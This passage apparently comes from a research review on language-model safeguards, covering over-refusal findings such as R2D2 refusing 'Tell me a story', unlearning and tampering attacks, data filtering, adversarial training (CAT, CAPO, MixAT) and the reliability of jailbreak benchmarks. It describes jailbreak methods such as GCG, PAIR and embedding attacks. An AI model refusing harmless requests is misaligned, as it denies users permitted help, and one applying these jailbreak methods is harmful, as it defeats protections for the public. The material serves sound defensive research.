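The evidence that knowledge survived is still good. Vectors computed on a quarter of the questions recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, so the attack was not merely fitted to particular questions. In a second test, the team taught Llama 2 invented facts from the TOFU benchmark and then made it unlearn them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones was at most 0.28 without the attack and at least 0.49 with it.

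Developers can therefore use these attacks to audit a model before releasing it. A model that answers a direct question wrongly may still contain the right answer, and an attack can reveal this with little compute. A failed attack does not show that the knowledge is absent, because a better attack may exist. An attack can also appear to recover knowledge when it has only pushed the model towards test-taking tricks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used four-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

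### What still holds once the weights are public

Refusal training affects how an open-weight model responds to people who use it as released, but it does not guarantee that a modified model will refuse harmful requests. The developer also cannot recall copies once they are released. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Some fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards.

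*TamperBench* also found the embedding attack comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while fine-tuning on harmful data gave average scores of about 0.8. *Soft Prompt Threats* had found the embedding attack slightly more effective than fine-tuning, but it used a different judge and different requests. The embedding attack may need the least compute to get past a refusal, even if another attack yields more useful answers.

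Training designed to resist tampering did little better. One method, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's result on the general test fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. When Hossain and colleagues weakened the fine-tuning attack and tuned the defences against it, one defence cut a model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. No defence held against the full-strength attack. Such defences may therefore help against accidents and low-effort attacks.

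There is better evidence for the durability of safeguards that keep hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents on hazardous biology. Their filter searched for blocked terms. One version then passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, while a stricter version removed all of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

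The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training typically failed within a few hundred steps. Attacks on the models' internal vectors, which resemble the embedding attack, raised scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models never saw the choices side by side. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks helped the models guess rather than recover hidden knowledge. This fits the results on unlearning, since an attack can recover only what the model has learned.

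Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which an attacker could manage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good data would be harder. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information if somebody put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and hazardous information in the prompt. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

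Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Between ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took steps that raised the model's loss on medical text. Schwinn and colleagues had defeated this method, called gradient ascent, on TOFU when it was applied after training. It worked much better during pretraining, in a model with 1 billion parameters. An attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model to the level of an unfiltered one.

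The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences but recommends combining it with others. It is less clear what developers should filter when useful and dangerous skills overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems. It also leaves open whether larger models would need stricter filters. The results so far come from models far smaller than the best open-weight ones.

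### Why developers release weights

A developer has to filter before training, so this safeguard depends on what developers want from a release. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the decision as a race. Each developer i chooses a_i = 0 to keep its model closed or a_i = 1 to open it, and its progress is

μ_i = d_i + δ_i a_i + the sum over rivals j of Δ_ji a_j.

Here d_i is the progress developer i makes alone, δ_i is what it gains from outside contributors and a better reputation if it opens its model, and Δ_ji is what it gains if rival j opens its model. The developer's payoff is its own progress minus that of its best rival. It therefore benefits from opening its model if this increases its own progress by more than it increases the best rival's, where the best rival may be a different developer after the release.

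Suppose that a leader stands at 10 and a follower at 6, and that either would gain 1 by releasing its model. The leader would gain another 0.2 by learning from the follower's model, and the follower would gain another 3 by learning from the leader's. The gap would narrow from 4 to 3.2 if the follower released its model, and to 2 if the leader did. So the follower releases its model and the leader doesn't. *Open Sourcing GPTs*, an economic model from the previous year, likewise predicts that a larger lead in quality favours staying closed.

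Developers can also open a model partly, for example by publishing the weights but not the training data. When a developer's degree of openness, a_i, can take any value from 0 to 1, Mladenovic and colleagues prove that the game always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. When the choice is yes or no, it is NP-hard to decide whether such an equilibrium exists besides the one where everybody stays closed, though standard software can handle a small number of developers. They call their game the first model of the AI race in which opening is an explicit choice. Economists had already modelled openness outside a race, and *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) includes partial openness.

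The race model is a plausible account of why trailing developers publish their weights, but Mladenovic and colleagues don't estimate the gains for any real company. They also assume that all developers know one another's gains. Neither the payoffs nor the paper's measure of social welfare (total scientific progress) includes harm from misuse. A developer in this race gains nothing by filtering its training data and loses ground if filtering slows it down.

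## Training language models to resist attacks, and testing whether they do (2024–2026)

A developer who has not filtered the training data can still try to harden a finished model with adversarial training. For language models, the computation required was an obstacle, because new attacks must be generated throughout training and attacks on text are slow. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann, Gidel and colleagues attack the embeddings instead. They ask whether a model trained this way also resists attacks written as ordinary text.

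### Training against altered embeddings

Each adversarial example consists of a harmful request x, a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful answer ŷ. The attacker adds a vector δ to the embedding of each token in the request. In *Soft Prompt Threats* such vectors could move any distance, but here none may be longer than a limit ε. For the models with 7 billion parameters, ε is between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. The program takes ten steps of the form

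δ_new = δ + α · sign(gradient of log p(ŷ | x + δ)),

where α is the step size and p is the probability that the model gives an answer. Each step is meant to make the harmful answer more likely. The defender then holds δ fixed and changes the model's parameters to lower

−½ log p(y | x + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(ordinary answer | ordinary request).

The first term favours the refusal and the second penalizes the harmful answer. The third trains the model on everyday conversations, seven for every harmful example, because otherwise the model could do well by refusing everything. The second term can keep falling, since a logarithm has no lower limit. In early runs it dominated the others, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added thresholds beyond which further reductions have little effect. They call this method CAT.

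In CAT, the attacker's loss depends only on the harmful answer, while the defender's also depends on the refusal and the everyday conversations, so CAT is not strictly a min-max problem. As with GANs, the convergence proofs for monotone games don't cover it.

The second method, CAPO, needs no everyday conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are p₀ and which sees the request without the attack:

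h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)].

The number h measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the refusal. CAPO minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², a loss taken from a method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means that the odds of refusal under attack should be e², or about 7.4, times the original model's odds without an attack. Overshooting the target raises the loss, which keeps the model close to the original and discourages it from refusing everything.

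### What it costs

Xhonneux and colleagues compare their approach with R2D2, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published earlier in 2024. R2D2 trains against GCG, an attack that appends a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string to make a chosen answer more likely. By Xhonneux and colleagues' count, each GCG attack during training takes 2,570 passes through the model, while an embedding attack takes 20.

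A full training run takes about 165.6 million passes with R2D2, 552,960 with CAPO and 234,000 with CAT. The paper's headline figure of 299 times less computation compares CAPO with R2D2, while CAT takes about 708 times fewer passes than R2D2. Part of the reduction comes from shorter training, since R2D2's run used 64,000 harmful examples, CAPO's about 23,000 and CAT's about 6,200.

The difference in dollar cost is about tenfold, which is much smaller than the difference in pass counts but still matters to a university laboratory. *MixAT* (2025), a later paper on adversarial training, puts the cost of training the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr at $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

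### The 2024 results

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by mutation and selection, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's replies. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

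| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
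| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 40 or 60 |

PAIR's success rate was 10% against CAT, lower than against R2D2, for which the paper's text gives 40% and its appendix 60%. Training on embeddings made GCG much less successful on every model. It protected less reliably against PAIR, which succeeded as often as before on Phi-3-mini with CAT, and nearly as often on Mistral.

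The models' resistance depended on the attacks used during training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with CAPO's loss but without any attack, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request out of 40. Training with a single attack step per example cut GCG's success rate on Gemma from 70% to 7.5%. The models also lost some quality. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 7.28 to 5.51 with CAT, slightly below R2D2's 5.74.

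Xhonneux and colleagues also report that resistance to embedding attacks correlates almost perfectly with resistance to GCG (r = 0.99, p = 0.0075), and suggest using embedding attacks, which take less compute, as a stand-in for GCG. In the standard test, those values are consistent only with a sample of four, for which p equals 1 − r before rounding. All the models compared were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, and four versions of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule. The results for PAIR on Mistral also suggest that the rule does not extend to every attack on text.

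### The model that would not tell a story

R2D2 looked both safe and useful in its published tests, but when Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with it, it refused "Tell me a story" and agreed to the same request with "Could you please" in front. It also agreed to explain how to build a bomb when asked politely. Most harmful requests in the training data were commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their grammar as well as their content.

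The usual tests missed this because only the safety tests use the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. Common tests of knowledge leave it out and ask the model to continue plain text. A model can therefore score well on usefulness even if it refuses almost everything in conversation, where users' harmless questions also go through the template.

Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands in the style of HarmBench to measure how often models refuse harmless requests. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them, and Zephyr with CAT answered nearly all. But on Phi-3-mini, CAT cut the share answered from 97.5% to 65%. When the team put 5,700 questions from a general knowledge test into the chat template, R2D2 refused 308, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

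### Later tests

*MixAT* retested the released models with a wider set of attacks, again on 40 HarmBench requests, and counted a request as broken if at least one attack worked. It also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Zephyr 7B | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
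| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |

CAT still stopped GCG, but an attacker who could try every attack succeeded on 70% of requests. *MixAT* also used CAT's public code to train newer models and found the same pattern. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, GCG's success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests, slightly more than on the original model. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, at least one attack worked on 82.5% of requests.

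One likely reason is that CAT protects a small region around the embeddings of the original request, and a thorough rewrite lies far outside it. *MixAT* proposes rewriting many of the training requests first and then attacking the embeddings of the rewritten versions. This lowered the combined success rate to between 7.5% and 25% on the four main models, but the three larger ones answered fewer than half of the harmless requests in XSTest after training. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

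Another reason may be the answer that the attacks aim for. GCG usually tries to make the model begin with "Sure, here". In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux, Gidel and colleagues asked several models for a harmless blog post about a software library and measured how likely they were to open with that phrase. Models trained with CAT were extremely unlikely to do so, probably because similar phrases marked the harmful answers in their training data. Avoiding the phrase would protect a model against GCG but do little against PAIR, which depends much less on a fixed opening.

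CAT also offers little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights. Xhonneux and colleagues found that embedding attacks without a length limit broke every model they had trained.

### More varied attacks, and a warning token

If a defence fails against prompts unlike those it was trained on, the training prompts should be more varied. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, also co-authored by Gidel, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write varied attack prompts. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one prompt that works and repeat it. Their method, based on generative flow networks, samples prompts with probability proportional to a score for harmfulness and naturalness, so it keeps producing many different high-scoring prompts. They then retrained the attacker model on the best prompts it had found.

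They fine-tuned Gemma 2B to refuse 1,024 of these prompts. The fine-tuned model withstood prompts from rival reinforcement learning methods better than versions trained on those methods' output, and its scores on general tests barely changed. However, the same classifier supplied the score during training and judged the final test, so prompts that exploit its mistakes would count as successes.

Both approaches try to make the model refuse. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (2025), Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues, again including Gidel, instead let the model answer but train it to produce one special token whenever the answer is harmful or about to become so. The training leaves the rest of the model's output nearly unchanged. The company that runs the model monitors the token's probability and withholds the answer if that probability passes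 a threshold.

On three small models, this method stopped nearly all attacks in which the attacker wrote the beginning of the answer or asked for up to 16 samples. On Llama 3.2, it did clearly better than CAT when the attacker wrote the beginning of the answer. The method assumes that the model runs on the company's computers. It doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can ignore the token and read the harmful answer.

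### How far to trust a success rate

Two papers report contradictory results for PAIR. In 2024, the attack succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr trained with CAT and on at least 40% against R2D2. In *MixAT* the order reversed, with 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2, even though both papers tested R2D2's published weights. Differences this large are unlikely to come from chance alone, so something in the set-up must matter, such as the model that rewrites the prompts or the judge that scores the answers.

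Beyer and colleagues examine how such differences arise, starting with the number of requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. They cite the CAT paper's 40 requests as an example of a small sample. By the same formula, CAPO's result on Phi-3-mini, where each attack failed on all 40 requests, is compatible with a true success rate of almost 9% per attack. The drops in GCG's success are too large to be explained by this uncertainty, but a difference of two or three requests is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

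Small software details can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 with several reasonable choices of template, numerical precision and token filter, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% without the system prompt. Against Llama 2, the attack reached 91% after 250 steps when the program accounted for an invisible space token that the model puts before each answer, and 63% when it did not. A defence tested with the faulty version would look much stronger than it is, and people would not notice the error from reading the output.

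Researchers usually let a language model judge whether an answer is harmful, which is another source of error. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than 5 million answers and found that, for some attacks, the estimated success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points. The gap also varied from model to model, so switching judges can change which model looks safer. In a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests, o1 was significantly safer according to an automatic judge (p ≈ 0.004), but the difference was not significant when people judged the answers (p ≈ 0.38).

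Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 1% of safe answers harmful and its mistakes are independent. An attack that never works but gets 60 attempts per request would then appear to succeed on about 45% of requests.

Beyer and colleagues recommend using full datasets for the main claims, reporting uncertainty, giving competing attacks the same budget and having people check around 100 answers for each new method. They also want researchers to report over-refusal alongside safety for every defence, which would have revealed R2D2's over-refusal immediately. They concede that small tests have a place, because GCG with its usual settings needs 256,000 forward passes per request, and 40 or 50 requests are enough to detect a large effect. That argument is reasonable for the CAT paper's main finding about GCG, but not for its finer comparisons.

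### Simpler problems, and what they leave out

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), a position paper co-written by Gidel, argues that researchers should change what they measure, because current tests don't separate whether a model has the right aims from whether an attacker can push it away from them. HarmBench, for example, counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid that, so a model can get a lower robustness score even when no attack has changed its behaviour.

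They also argue that automatic attacks on language models are too weak to measure robustness well. With image classifiers, an attack without limits would almost always succeed, so a failure pointed to a mistake in the test. Automatic attacks on text often fail even against undefended models and still do worse than skilled people, so a low success rate may reflect a poor search rather than a robust model.

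One remedy they propose is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. Researchers then know that a successful input exists, and can measure how well an attack finds it without needing a judge to decide whether the output is harmful. Another is to test one narrow behaviour at a time, such as the use of slurs, which software can detect easily. Schwinn and colleagues also ask academics to work mainly on open-weight models, which stay fixed, instead of commercial systems, which may change between tests.

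The best objection, which they raise themselves, is that researchers could make steady progress on such problems while real systems stay vulnerable. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when the colours or weather in a picture changed. People, not automated attacks, discovered that many language models comply with harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. Real products also have filters and monitoring, which attackers may target instead of the model.

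Schwinn and colleagues reply that they intend narrow tests to complement broad ones. This is convincing for comparing search algorithms, where a planted key gives a clear right answer, but less so for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a narrow test covers only the failures its designers thought of. For example, a benchmark for slurs would not have revealed that R2D2 answers requests about bombs when the user says "please".
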